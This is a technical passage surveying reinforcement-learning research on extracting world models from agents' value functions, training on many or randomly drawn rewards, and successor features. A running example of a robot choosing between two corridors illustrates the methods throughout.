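An analyst who has the agent's action values, policies and rewards can calculate every $M_g(s')$. Only the transition probabilities are unknown, and each reward gives one linear equation in them for each state and action. For a given state and action, these equations form the system $M\,p(s,a) = Q(s,a)$, where the matrix $M$ has one row per reward and one column per state.

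In the building, the robot gets its reward one step after entering a corridor, so under the old reward arriving in either corridor is worth 0.9. Let $x$ be the probability that "left" leads to L, and $1-x$ the probability that it leads to R. The old reward gives the equation $0.9x + 0.9(1-x) = 0.9$, which is true for every $x$. Suppose the agent has also learned values for the reward that subtracts 2 for leaving L. Under that reward, arriving in L and turning left are both worth −0.9. This gives a second equation, $-0.9x + 0.9(1-x) = -0.9$, whose only solution is $x = 1$.

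### P-learning

Q-learning adjusts an agent's values until they are consistent with the environment. Letcher and colleagues introduce a method called P-learning that works the other way round. It holds the values fixed and adjusts a candidate model until a Bellman update with that model leaves the values unchanged. If the candidate is a table of probabilities, each step is

$$p_{n+1}(s,a) = p_n(s,a) - \alpha M^\top\big(M p_n(s,a) - Q(s,a)\big)$$

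where $\alpha$ is the step size. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the probabilities for each state and action settle at

$$(I - M^+ M)\,p_0 + M^+ Q$$

Here $p_0$ is the initial guess and $M^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$, which generalises the inverse to matrices that don't have one. The first term is the part of the initial guess that no equation constrains, and the second is the part of the answer that the values determine. With only the old reward, the choice between L and R depends on the guess through the first term. If the columns of $M$ are linearly independent, that term is zero and the guess has no effect.

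These updates can produce negative probabilities, or probabilities that don't sum to one. The analyst can correct the probabilities after each step or use a neural network whose outputs are always valid probabilities. With a network, the method needs two independent samples of the next state to estimate the direction of each update. Both samples come from the candidate model, so the analyst doesn't have to return to the same state in a real environment to get the second one. In the experiments, extracting a model never took more than 10 seconds.

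### The number of rewards

Letcher and colleagues prove that the following numbers of rewards are enough in environments with finitely many states.

| Possible outcomes of an action | Rewards that suffice |
|---|---|
| One | 1 |
| At most $N$ states, and the analyst knows which | $N-1$ |
| At most $N$ states, but the analyst doesn't know which | $2N-1$ |
| Any number of states | the number of states |

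The counts hold for generic rewards. If every state's reward is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, the probability of an exception is zero.

In the deterministic case, an action's value equals the worth of a single next state, so the analyst can identify that state by finding the one whose worth matches. This fails only if two states have the same worth under every reward function. For a fixed policy, the worths are an invertible linear function of the rewards, so two states tie only if the rewards satisfy a particular equation exactly. For L and R, the equation is that leaving either state gives the same reward.

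Rewards written by people often satisfy such equations. One example is a single reward for reaching the goal of a maze. Letcher and colleagues suggest adding a random amount to each state's reward, which breaks every tie with probability one. A reward that falls off as a Gaussian with distance from a target also works for almost every target position.

One reward function is enough only if the analyst knows that each action has a single outcome. Otherwise, an action that leads to a state worth 1 looks the same as one with an even chance of reaching a state worth 0 or a state worth 2. Each reward function gives only one average over the possible next states, so determining a distribution over many states takes many reward functions. Using one reward function per state, with a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere, determines the dynamics for almost every policy and discount factor. In one environment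 with three states, the equations fail to determine the dynamics only when the discount factor is exactly $1/\sqrt{2}$.

If the analyst knows the $N$ possible next states, $N-1$ reward functions are enough, because the probabilities must sum to one and this provides the last equation. If the analyst doesn't know the states, two candidate distributions may have none in common. The equations must then cover up to $2N$ states, which takes $2N-1$ reward functions.

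Using more policies or discount factors cannot always replace using a second reward function. Suppose an action leads to one of three states that the agent can never leave, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at every step. The expected reward per step is 1 whether the three states are equally likely or have probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A state with reward $r$ at every step has value $r/(1-\gamma)$, so changing the discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies all three values by the same number, and the two distributions still have the same expected value. Changing the policy makes no difference because the agent cannot leave these states. Letcher and colleagues show that, with four or more states, this kind of ambiguity can arise whatever the single reward function is.

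In the example, a second reward function that is nonzero only in the middle state would be enough to distinguish the two distributions, because the probability of reaching that state is 1/3 in one and 0.6 in the other.

In continuous environments, the guarantees mostly depend on how much of the state space the goals cover. If a deterministic environment rewards the agent for coming within a fixed distance of a goal and then ends the episode, the proof requires goals throughout the state space. These goals must also cover velocities if velocity is part of the state. When transitions are random, the proofs apply only if the agent follows the same policy for every goal.

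### How accurate the values must be

Suppose the owner gives a reward of 1.01 for leaving L and 1 for leaving R. The two corridors no longer have equal value, so this one reward function identifies the dynamics if the agent's values are exact. The true value of turning left is 0.9 × 1.01 = 0.909, while the model that swaps the corridors gives 0.9. The difference is only 0.009, so an agent whose values are off by 1% may not be able to tell the two models apart.

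Letcher and colleagues calculate how much error the matching method can tolerate. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error in the action values for any state and action, added up over the goals. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest difference in worth between any two states, also added up over the goals. With $m$ actions, the method recovers the true dynamics if

$$\epsilon < \frac{\Delta}{2(1+\gamma m)}$$

If the agent follows the same policy for every goal, as it must with a single goal, the limit rises to $\Delta/(2(1+\gamma))$. No method can guarantee recovery if $\epsilon$ is $\Delta/2$ or more. In the building, $\Delta$ is 0.009, so the matching method guarantees recovery up to an error of about 0.0024, and no method can guarantee it at 0.0045 or above.

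Such a small difference also provides little training signal for a value-equivalent model to learn the right corridor. A model that swaps the two corridors would be off by only 0.009 on the value of turning left, a squared error of 0.000081. If the owner subtracts 2 for leaving L, the swapped and correct models differ by 1.8 on that value, 200 times the original error of 0.009.

With random transitions, errors in the values carry over into the probabilities. If "left" may lead to either corridor, the reward of 1.01 gives

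$$x = \frac{Q - 0.9}{0.009}$$

where $Q$ is the agent's value for "left". An error of 0.001 in $Q$ changes the estimated probability of reaching L by 0.11. With the penalty of 2, the same error changes it by less than 0.001. The number of rewards is therefore a poor guide by itself, since several rewards that treat states almost alike can leave the dynamics nearly as uncertain as one.

The limits on $\epsilon$ assume the worst pattern of errors, and real errors may do less harm. If an agent overestimates the value of arriving in L as 0.95 and also gives "left" a value of 0.95, the matching method still finds L because it compares the agent's values with one another. Errors that are consistent across states can therefore cancel.

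### Experiments with a few goals

Letcher and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on a few goals, extracted a model from each agent's values, and used that model to plan for goals the agent had never trained on. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

The experiments used three versions of Four Rooms, each with 68 open cells. In the deterministic version, one goal was enough to recover every transition, and the resulting plans were optimal on two new tasks that involved avoiding unsafe cells. The reward for the training goal included a random amount for every cell, so this result doesn't show that an ordinary reward of 1 at the goal would have been enough.

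In the windy version, the agent moves in its chosen direction half the time and to each side a quarter of the time. The analysts built into the method the fact that the agent can only stay where it is or move to one of the four neighbouring cells. The theory requires four generic rewards for these five candidate next cells. With four goals, plans came within about 1% of the best possible return.

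In the last version, four cells teleport the agent to a random cell in the opposite room. Twenty goals were enough for plans within about 0.1% of the best return, although the general theorem requires 68. But no action in this version has more than 16 possible outcomes, so 31 generic rewards would be enough for an analyst who knew that limit.

The Reacher agents trained on four target positions for the tip of the arm. Their action values were poor, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted model was only $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$. Part of the reason may be that errors in the action values cancel out. Plans made with the model were close to optimal for reaching a more distant position, a particular pair of joint angles and a particular pair of joint velocities, even though no training reward included velocity. Across 42 network sizes, agents with higher returns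 on the training goals had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error.

Four goals are far fewer than the theory requires in a continuous environment, so something else must help select the right dynamics. One candidate is the network that P-learning fits. It starts by predicting that the state hardly changes and then learns a smooth correction, which may favour simple dynamics among those that fit the values.

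In Mountain Car, one agent trained on four goal positions and another on four goal velocities, and the two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can encode nearly the same model. But the extraction used the same network and settings for both agents, so it may have introduced the same errors into both models.

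The researchers suggest, as an informal hypothesis, that an agent trained on a few goals tends to encode accurate dynamics for all the variables that depend on one another. These would include position and velocity, but not whether the vase is broken.

### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) recovers dynamics from an agent's choices alone, without its values. The agent receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The agent is competent if, for every such goal, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

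The analyst gives the agent a choice between two sub-goals that it can't both achieve and observes which it pursues. For example, suppose the robot could return to the junction after each trip. The analyst could let it either turn left 100 times and reach L at most 30 times, or turn left 100 times and reach L more than 30 times. A competent robot tends to pick the likelier option. By varying the number 30, the analyst can find the point where the robot switches, which reveals roughly how often "left" leads to L. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimated probability $\hat p$ of any transition with true probability $p$ satisfies

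$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.075 for an outcome that happens half the time. For an outcome that happens 1% of the time, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. An agent can therefore be competent at long sequences of goals without learning how likely a rare accident is.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is only good at goals it must achieve with its next action, an analyst can learn nothing useful about the transition probabilities from its choices. The analyst can learn much more from its action values. With a discount of 0 and a reward of 1 for arriving in a given state, the value of an action is the probability that it leads there. With one such reward function for each state, the analyst could recover the whole transition table from the action values, but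 could learn from the agent's choices only which action is most likely to lead to each state.

To recover the dynamics from an agent's choices, the proof needs the agent to be competent at many goals. Letcher and colleagues count $n|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|$ of them, which in Four Rooms is 18,496 for each unit of depth. The goals must also distinguish the states in question. A robot that can carry out any sequence of deliveries, but has never had to reach L rather than R, doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments and proves that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

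### What an analyst can recover and what the agent uses

P-learning requires the analyst to know the full state, the agent's action values and every reward the agent trained on. If a reward is wrong, the method would search for dynamics that make up for the mistake. Letcher and colleagues have not tested it on very large finite environments, and their theory doesn't cover agents that see only part of the state, such as a robot with a camera.

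Even when an analyst can recover accurate dynamics, the agent may not be able to use them. On its own, the Reacher agent could only pursue the goals it had trained on. It had no policy for reaching a given velocity, so the researchers had to extract a model and plan in it on a grid of states to get one. A planner such as MuZero has a similar limitation, because it plans with its own learned model. If that model swaps two corridors, the search uses the wrong layout, even if an analyst could work out the right one from the agent's values.

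Evidence about what a value function has learned can also be hard to interpret. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent trained on one reward function in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They changed a few details of a state and recorded the effect on its predicted value. The agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe, and in 95.6% of the test states the predicted value was highest when both were present. Naderi and colleagues conclude that the value function contains an implicit world model. But a value function can pass this test by recognising states in which a reward is close, without determining which state follows from each action.

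The same value function also relied on a shortcut, using the agent's inventory to estimate how many rewards were left. Crafter rewards each achievement only the first time, so an agent with many items usually has few rewards left to collect. When the researchers replaced early-game items with late-game items, the predicted value fell in both early and late scenes in 89.1% of comparisons. If a new reward function rewarded every item the agent collected, this shortcut would give the wrong values.

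## Training on many or randomly drawn rewards

If a second reward can make a model separate L from R, a designer can add such rewards before anyone needs them. These rewards are hard to choose because the designer doesn't know what the owner will want later. Some researchers use a large collection of tasks written by people, and others draw reward functions at random.

### How extra rewards enter training

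The simplest use of an extra reward is as a further prediction target. The network keeps a single encoder and gains one more output, which predicts the extra reward or its value. Goldfeder, So and Lipson (2025), in *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard loss for a network with weights $\theta$ and $k$ auxiliary tasks:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{primary}}(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}^{(i)}(\theta)$$

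where $\lambda_i$ sets how much auxiliary task $i$ counts. In the building, the old reward gives the encoder no reason to separate L from R. Suppose the designer adds an auxiliary reward of −1 for leaving L and 1 for leaving R. If the robot leaves both equally often, a shared code has a squared error of at least 1. Separate codes bring the error down to 0, so training now favours them.

The robot's policy still serves only its original task. Poorly chosen auxiliary tasks can also make a network worse at its main task, according to evidence cited by Goldfeder and colleagues. In their own work on image classification, auxiliary labels raised accuracy on one task from 71.9% to about 76%.

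A designer can instead treat the extra rewards as tasks for the agent to learn. The agent can train a single policy $\pi(a|s,z)$, where $z$ describes the reward, and act on a new reward as soon as it has a description. Or it can train one world model on all the tasks and plan with it.

### Functional reward encodings

In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) train a policy of this kind from recorded states and actions without reward labels.

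They begin with the description $z$. Each training step draws a random reward function $\eta$ and labels 32 recorded states with it. A transformer, a type of neural network that can process a set of items, turns the 32 pairs of state and reward into a list of numbers, $z$. A decoder then receives $z$ and eight other states, and predicts their rewards. The two networks train together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{8} \log q\big(\eta(s_k)\,|\,s_k, z\big) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\,|\,\text{32 pairs})\,\big\|\,u(z)\big)\right]$$

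The first term is high when the decoder predicts the rewards well. The second term keeps $z$ compact by penalising codes that differ from a fixed Gaussian $u$. Because the decoder predicts rewards for states outside the 32, $z$ has to describe the reward function as a whole.

Once the encoder has converged, Frans and colleagues freeze it, so that the code for a given reward stays the same while the policy learns. They then draw another random reward, encode 32 labelled states as $z$, and train the policy and its value functions on that reward with $z$ as an extra input. They use implicit Q-learning, which avoids estimating values for actions that are not in the data.

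To set a new task, someone labels 32 states with the new reward. The encoder turns these labelled states into $z$, and the policy acts on $z$ without further training. The agent has no world model to plan with, so the policy must already have learned suitable behaviour.

That depends on the rewards used in training, which come in equal shares from three families:

- **Goals.** The reward is −1 at every step until the agent reaches a state drawn from the data, and 0 when it gets there.
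- **Linear functions.** The reward is a weighted sum of the state variables with random weights. Each weight has a 90% chance of being set to zero, so most of these rewards depend on few variables.
- **Random networks.** A small neural network with random weights computes the reward from the state.

If one state variable recorded whether the vase was broken, it would affect about one in ten of the linear rewards. It would affect the output of nearly every random network, but mixed with all the other variables.

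Frans and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks: AntMaze, where a four-legged robot moves through a maze; ExORL, which contains data from simulated bodies exploring without a task; and Kitchen, where a robot completes jobs such as opening a microwave. They compared it with successor features and forward-backward representations, two methods that treat a reward as a weighted sum of learned features. These are the 2024 scores, out of 100:

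| Test | Functional encodings | Forward-backward | Successor features |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, all tasks | 52.8 | 25.8 | 11.8 |
| ExORL walker, goals | 94 | 58 | 100 |
| ExORL cheetah, goals | 58 | 1 | 0 |
| ExORL walker, speed | 34 | 64 | 38 |
| ExORL cheetah, speed | 20 | 51 | 25 |
| Kitchen | 66 | 3 | 1 |
| Average of the three benchmarks | 57 | 24 | 18 |

The other two methods received 5,120 labelled states instead of 32, but the forward-backward agent was much better than functional encodings only on the speed tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward encoding, because the other two methods also trained their policies differently. On reaching goals in AntMaze, functional encodings scored 48.8 and the other two methods scored about 0. An agent trained only to reach goals, using implicit Q-learning, scored 40.0, so some of the gap may come from the learning method.

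Frans and colleagues also trained AntMaze agents on different subsets of the reward families, with the same total amount of training:

| Training rewards | Reaching goals | Moving in a direction | Random noise rewards | Following paths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three families | 48.8 | 55.2 | 21.3 | 63.8 | 47.3 |
| Goals | 66.0 | 6.6 | 23.5 | 8.3 | 26.1 |
| Linear | 6.0 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 50.5 | 31.6 |
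| Networks | 24.0 | −6.6 | 18.5 | 65.4 | 25.3 |
| Goals and linear | 54.0 | 67.1 | 10.7 | 55.8 | 46.9 |
| Goals and networks | 52.0 | 5.1 | 19.7 | 58.6 | 33.8 |
| Linear and networks | 8.0 | 47.9 | 14.8 | 58.5 | 32.3 |

They conclude that performance improves as the training rewards become more diverse. But leaving out the random-network rewards lowered the average score by only 0.4 points, well within the variation between training runs. It mattered more whether training included rewards similar to the test rewards. Every agent trained without linear rewards did badly at moving in a given direction. Large enough networks can approximate any reward function, but randomly drawn ones may almost never produce a reward similar to the one being tested.

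### Predicting sums of random features

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning that Transfers using Random Features*, use random functions but keep a planner. They create 2,048 small neural networks with random weights and never train them. Each network turns a state and action into a number, called a random feature. A larger network then learns to predict each feature's discounted sum over the next $H$ steps, given the current state and a sequence of $H$ actions:

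$$\psi_k(s, a_1, \ldots, a_H) \approx \sum_{h=1}^{H} \gamma^{h-1} \phi_k(s_h, a_h)$$

When the agent receives rewards for a new task, it fits weights $w_k$ so that $\sum_k w_k \phi_k$ matches those rewards. It then applies the same weights to the predicted sums $\psi_k$, and $\sum_k w_k \psi_k$ gives the total reward for any sequence of actions. The agent uses these totals for model predictive control, scoring 1,024 random sequences at each step.

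Two features are enough for the building. Suppose their random values are 0.2 and 0.6 on leaving L, 0.7 and −0.4 on leaving R, and 0 at S. The new reward is −1 for leaving L and 1 for leaving R, which the weights 0.4 and −1.8 reproduce exactly. For "left", the discounted sums are 0.18 and 0.54, so the score is 0.4 × 0.18 − 1.8 × 0.54 = −0.9. For "right", they are 0.63 and −0.36, and the score is 0.9, so the robot turns right. A network that swapped or merged the corridors would have predicted the wrong sums during training, before the new reward was introduced.

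Chen and colleagues give the network every action in the sequence, so its predictions don't depend on an old policy, unlike those of the multi-step models in the LoCA experiments. The network also never takes its own predictions as input, so small errors don't build up as they do in a one-step model. On new tasks for a simulated one-legged robot, its error in predicted reward was about half that of a one-step model (25.7 against 50.2). On a double pendulum, it was about a sixth (65.1 against 395.4).

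On four Meta-World tasks, the agent adapted to new goals faster than two agents with one-step models and an agent with successor features. The one-legged robot was tested on standing, jumping, running backwards and sprinting. The training data had no labels for these rewards but came partly from policies trained for those four behaviours, so the experiment shows transfer to new rewards more than to unfamiliar behaviour.

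With camera images, the agent roughly matched Dreamer at reaching a target and turning on a tap, but did much worse at opening a door. Chen and colleagues suggest that random features respond to changes in the pixels regardless of whether they matter to the task. A small vase would probably cause the same difficulty, because breaking it would change most features only slightly. A penalty for breaking it would therefore need large weights, which the regression method penalises.

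### Which rewards to draw

Many of the rewards in a uniform distribution give the agent little to learn from. Suppose each state's reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Along a path through 100 different states, the rewards mostly cancel, so the undiscounted total is typically about 10 in either direction, out of a possible 100. Reward labels for 32 of those states would also provide no information about the other 68.

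Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, analyse a version of this problem for rewards of the form $\phi(s)^\top z$. Many methods draw the task vector $z$ uniformly from all vectors of length 1. Let $\psi^\pi$ be the expected discounted sum of features under policy $\pi$, so that the policy's return is $(\psi^\pi)^\top z$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $\psi^\pi$ across policies, their returns for a given task have variance $z^\top \Sigma z$. The squares of the $d$ entries of $z$ sum to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and

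$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[z^\top \Sigma z\big] = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance across all features. Suppose this total is 1, because the policies differ only in which corridor they use. With 50 features, the returns have an average variance of 0.02, and with 1,000 features, 0.001. Most of the drawn rewards then barely distinguish turning left from turning right.

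Scaling down a reward does not change which policy is best, so this is a problem only if training errors are large enough to hide the differences. Bendib and colleagues argue that they are. The proof that the variance tends to zero also assumes that an environment allows only a limited variety of behaviour, so each added feature eventually contributes less and less. In their measurements on three simulated bodies, the average variance fell rapidly between 5 and 1,000 features, which is consistent with the proof.

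A random task vector can also favour a combination of features that no recorded behaviour produces, perhaps because the combination is physically impossible. An agent learning only from recorded data cannot try actions that might produce it, so it has to guess their effects.

Bendib and colleagues' remedy is to take task vectors from the data. They select 10,000 stretches of recorded behaviour of random lengths, and compute for each stretch $\tau$

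$$z_\tau = \frac{\tilde\psi^\tau}{\|\tilde\psi^\tau\|}, \qquad \tilde\psi^\tau = \sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)$$

Of all task vectors of length 1, $z_\tau$ gives that stretch of behaviour the highest return, though some other behaviour may get an even higher return on the same task. The method fits a smooth distribution, a mixture of Gaussians, to these vectors and draws training tasks from it. The rest of training is unchanged.

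This raised scores by 20% on average, with gains in 13 of 15 comparisons and similar results in the other two. The tests covered standing, walking, running, jumping and flipping, depending on the body. One experiment compared different ways of choosing tasks:

| Source of training tasks | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 464 | 560 | 634 |
| Whole recordings | 482 | 488 | 421 |
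| Stretches of recordings | 512 | 579 | 678 |
| Distribution fitted to stretches | 579 | 611 | 704 |

For the quadruped, task vectors taken from whole recordings gave worse results than uniformly sampled ones. Bendib and colleagues attribute this to recordings in which the robot falls over and can't recover, because task vectors from those recordings mostly reward the fall. Taking tasks from data helps only if the recorded behaviour is worth learning.

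The advantage of drawing tasks from the data grew with the number of features. Cheetah and walker agents trained on uniformly sampled tasks had almost completely failed by 750 features, while those trained on tasks from the data remained fairly stable up to 1,000. Mixing in uniform tasks generally lowered scores. These results are good evidence against uniform sampling for movement tasks, which resemble the recorded behaviour.

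The evidence is weaker when the new reward includes a penalty. Suppose one feature is active in L and another in R. Trips through the two corridors give the task vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The owner's new reward points in the direction (−1, 1), which no trip produces. Here that doesn't matter, because the policy for (0, 1) already turns right. In a larger building, the agent might have to generalise from rewards for doing things to a penalty for a side effect, which Bendib and colleagues did not test.

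### One world model for many tasks

Hansen and colleagues trained an agent called Newt on 200 tasks made by people rather than drawn at random. The tasks fall into ten groups, including robot arms, walking robots and Atari games. On 20 unseen tasks, Newt had an average score of 0.192 before any further training, compared with 0.013 for an untrained agent. After 100,000 steps of practice on each task, Newt scored 0.868 and the agent that started untrained scored 0.480.

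Newt's earlier training clearly made learning faster, but its first attempts at the new tasks were poor. Some of these tasks also involved new bodies, so the test changed more than the reward. The wording of the instruction also affected success. Replacing the object's name with "cube" raised success from 0.3% to 21.0% in six tasks that required pushing an unfamiliar object, but lowered it from 10.5% to 0% in tasks that required picking objects up. Newt may therefore fail at a new task because it misinterprets the instruction, even if its model has already learned the dynamics the task requires.

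Newt's dynamics model also takes the instruction as an input, so in the building example it could predict that "left" leads to L under one instruction and to R under another. Sharing a network across tasks makes this less likely, but the training objective does not require the predicted dynamics to be the same across instructions. A designer who wants to change only the reward would be safer with dynamics that do not depend on the instruction.

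Planning may account for only part of Newt's success. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that MR.Q, a model-free agent that learns its representation by prediction, matches or outperforms Newt on several of the same task groups, including Atari and Meta-World.

### Coverage and cost

Training on many rewards helps with a new one if the training rewards depended on the same variables and the data contain the behaviour that the new reward requires. The second condition appears in Chen and colleagues' error bound, which grows as $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the data. Making that pair 100 times rarer makes the bound 10 times larger. If the robot never broke a vase during data collection, the bound does not limit the error under a penalty for breaking one.

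The agent must also recognise the new reward from its description. Suppose 1% of recorded states show a broken vase. A random set of 32 states would include none of them 72% of the time, and a functional reward encoder would then get no information about the penalty for a broken vase. Frans and colleagues avoid a similar problem with goals by including the goal among the labelled states. An owner could likewise include states with a broken vase.

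An agent cannot handle some rewards, however many it trains on. Functional reward encodings assume that the reward depends only on the current state, so an owner who wants the robot to visit one room before another would have to add the order of visits to the state. Bendib and colleagues' method cannot recover a reward outside the span of its features, whichever tasks it draws.

A model that covers more rewards also needs more capacity, so value equivalence gradually loses its advantage of needing less. In AntMaze, an agent trained only on goal-reaching rewards scored 66.0 at reaching goals, compared with 48.8 for the agent trained on all three reward families. But both had the same training budget, so the difference may come from less practice on goals as well as limited capacity.

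In Chen and colleagues' theory, halving the error takes four times as many random features. Their agent uses eight large networks, with about 134 million weights between their hidden layers alone. In practice, more features did not always help. On a reaching task, the average return was 765 with 128 features, 855 with 1,024 and 802 with 4,096, although these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The agent also adapted more slowly with more features.

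Newt is smaller, with 20 million trainable parameters, but training it on one consumer graphics card would take about 11 days. It also learned from demonstrations by 200 single-task agents, which had used ten times as many steps of experience as Newt. Hansen and colleagues found that larger models helped when there were many tasks, and they expect that model size will need to grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

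Training on many rewards may take fewer resources when the tasks use the same body. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) trains a world model for up to 14 simulated humanoid tasks, such as walking, crawling and balancing. The paper reports that its 16-million-parameter model learns from less experience than competing agents without needing a larger network.

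## Successor features

Chen and colleagues' agent predicts discounted sums of random features for a given sequence of actions. Successor features are the same kind of sum, but for a policy rather than a fixed sequence, so an agent can use them to choose an action without searching through sequences. In the standard version, the designer also picks meaningful features, such as whether the robot broke a vase.

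### From future states to future features

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed describing each state by the states that tend to follow it. For a fixed policy $\pi$, this successor representation is a table of expected future visits, with later visits counting for less:

$$M^\pi(s, s^+) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\{s_t = s^+\} \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

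The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{s_t = s^+\}$ is 1 if the agent is in state $s^+$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. To get the value of $s$, the agent multiplies each table entry for $s$ by the reward in the corresponding state and adds the results. If the robot turns left at the junction, the entries for S, L and R are 1, 0.9 and 0. If the reward for leaving L is 1, the value of S is 0.9. When the owner changes that reward to −1, the table stays the same and the value becomes −0.9.

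In matrix form, $M^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$, the same kind of inverse that adds up a model's one-step errors along a path. Lehnert and Littman show that if the agent has such a table for every possible first action, it can recover all the transition probabilities, so a complete successor representation holds as much information about the dynamics as a one-step model.

Such a table is impractical for a robot with a camera, so Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, count features instead. If the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features, $r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top w$, and $\phi_k$ is the feature vector at the $k$-th step, the action value is

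$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\phi_1^\top w + \gamma\,\phi_2^\top w + \cdots\big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\phi_1 + \gamma\,\phi_2 + \cdots\big]^\top w = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

The weights come out of the expectation because they are the same at every step. What remains, $\psi^\pi(s,a)$, is the vector of successor features. It satisfies

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi^\pi(s', \pi(s'))\big]$$

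This is a Bellman update with features in place of the reward, so any method that learns action values can learn successor features too.

In the building, let the features be "reached the goal" and "broke the vase". Leaving L gives (1, 1), leaving R gives (1, 0), and the turn at S gives (0, 0). The recursion then gives $0.9 \times (1, 1)$ for "left" and $0.9 \times (1, 0)$ for "right".

| Turn at S | Successor features | Value with weights (1, 0) | Value with weights (1, −2) |
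|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Right | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Under the old reward, which has weights (1, 0), the two turns have equal value. The owner's penalty changes the weights to (1, −2), so the robot turns right without learning anything more about the building.

If the designer had left out the vase feature, both turns would have a single successor feature of 0.9, and no weight could give them different values. Given equal numbers of labelled trips through each corridor, regression would set the weight to 0, as happens when L and R share a code. Ordinary action values have the same defect because they are successor features with only one feature, the old reward.

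An engineer who notices that the vase feature is missing can still add it. Each feature has its own recursion, so the agent can learn the new feature's sums from recorded experience without changing the others, provided the recordings show which trips broke the vase.

### Combining several policies

The policy after the turn usually affects the features, but it doesn't in this building because each corridor has only one way out. Suppose instead that a robot is in a straight corridor with charger A at one end and charger B at the other, and each trip ends at either charger. Its features record which charger it reached, and it has learned successor features only for the policy of going to A. The owner now sets the reward to 1 for reaching either charger.

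If the robot is seven steps from A and three from B, the best plan is to go to B, which is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$. But the stored features describe a policy that always goes to A. Under that policy, a step towards A is worth $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$, while a step towards B is worth $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$ because the robot then turns back. The robot therefore goes to A, even though its features and weights are both correct.

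Storing a second set of successor features, for the policy of going to B, solves this problem. Adding the best values for the two chargers would not, because the sum is 0.53 + 0.81 = 1.34 and the robot can never collect more than 1. The value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of features, but the value of the best policy generally isn't, because the best policy changes with the weights. Barreto and colleagues instead take the maximum:

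$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i\, \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w$$

In generalised policy improvement, the agent finds, for each action, the stored policy that would do best afterwards under the new reward. It then takes the action with the highest resulting value. In the corridor, a step towards B scores 0.81, while a step towards A scores 0.66 because the best stored policy from there turns round and goes to B. The robot therefore goes to B. It chooses again at every step, so it can switch between stored policies.

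The method guarantees that the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy in every state. To see why, let $Q^{\max}(s,a)$ be the highest value of action $a$ in state $s$ under any stored policy, and run one Bellman update on it under the combined policy. In the next state, the combined policy takes the action with the highest $Q^{\max}$, which is worth at least as much as the action any stored policy would take there, so the update can't lower $Q^{\max}$ anywhere. Repeated updates converge to the combined policy's true values, which are therefore at least $Q^{\max}$. In the corridor, the combined policy does better than both stored policies, since each of them goes to the wrong charger from one half of the corridor.

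If the stored values are off by up to $\epsilon$, the guarantee weakens to

$$Q^\pi(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount of 0.9, an error of 0.01 could cost up to 0.2.

Being as good as the stored policies means little if they are all poor for the new reward. Barreto and colleagues therefore also bound the loss compared with the best possible policy. If stored policy $j$ is optimal for weights $w_j$, the loss on a new reward with weights $w$ is at most

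$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \|w - w_j\| + \epsilon\Big)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the longest feature vector. The bound grows with the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights for which the agent has a policy. Barreto and colleagues suggest using this distance to save memory, by storing a new policy only when its weights are far enough from those already covered.

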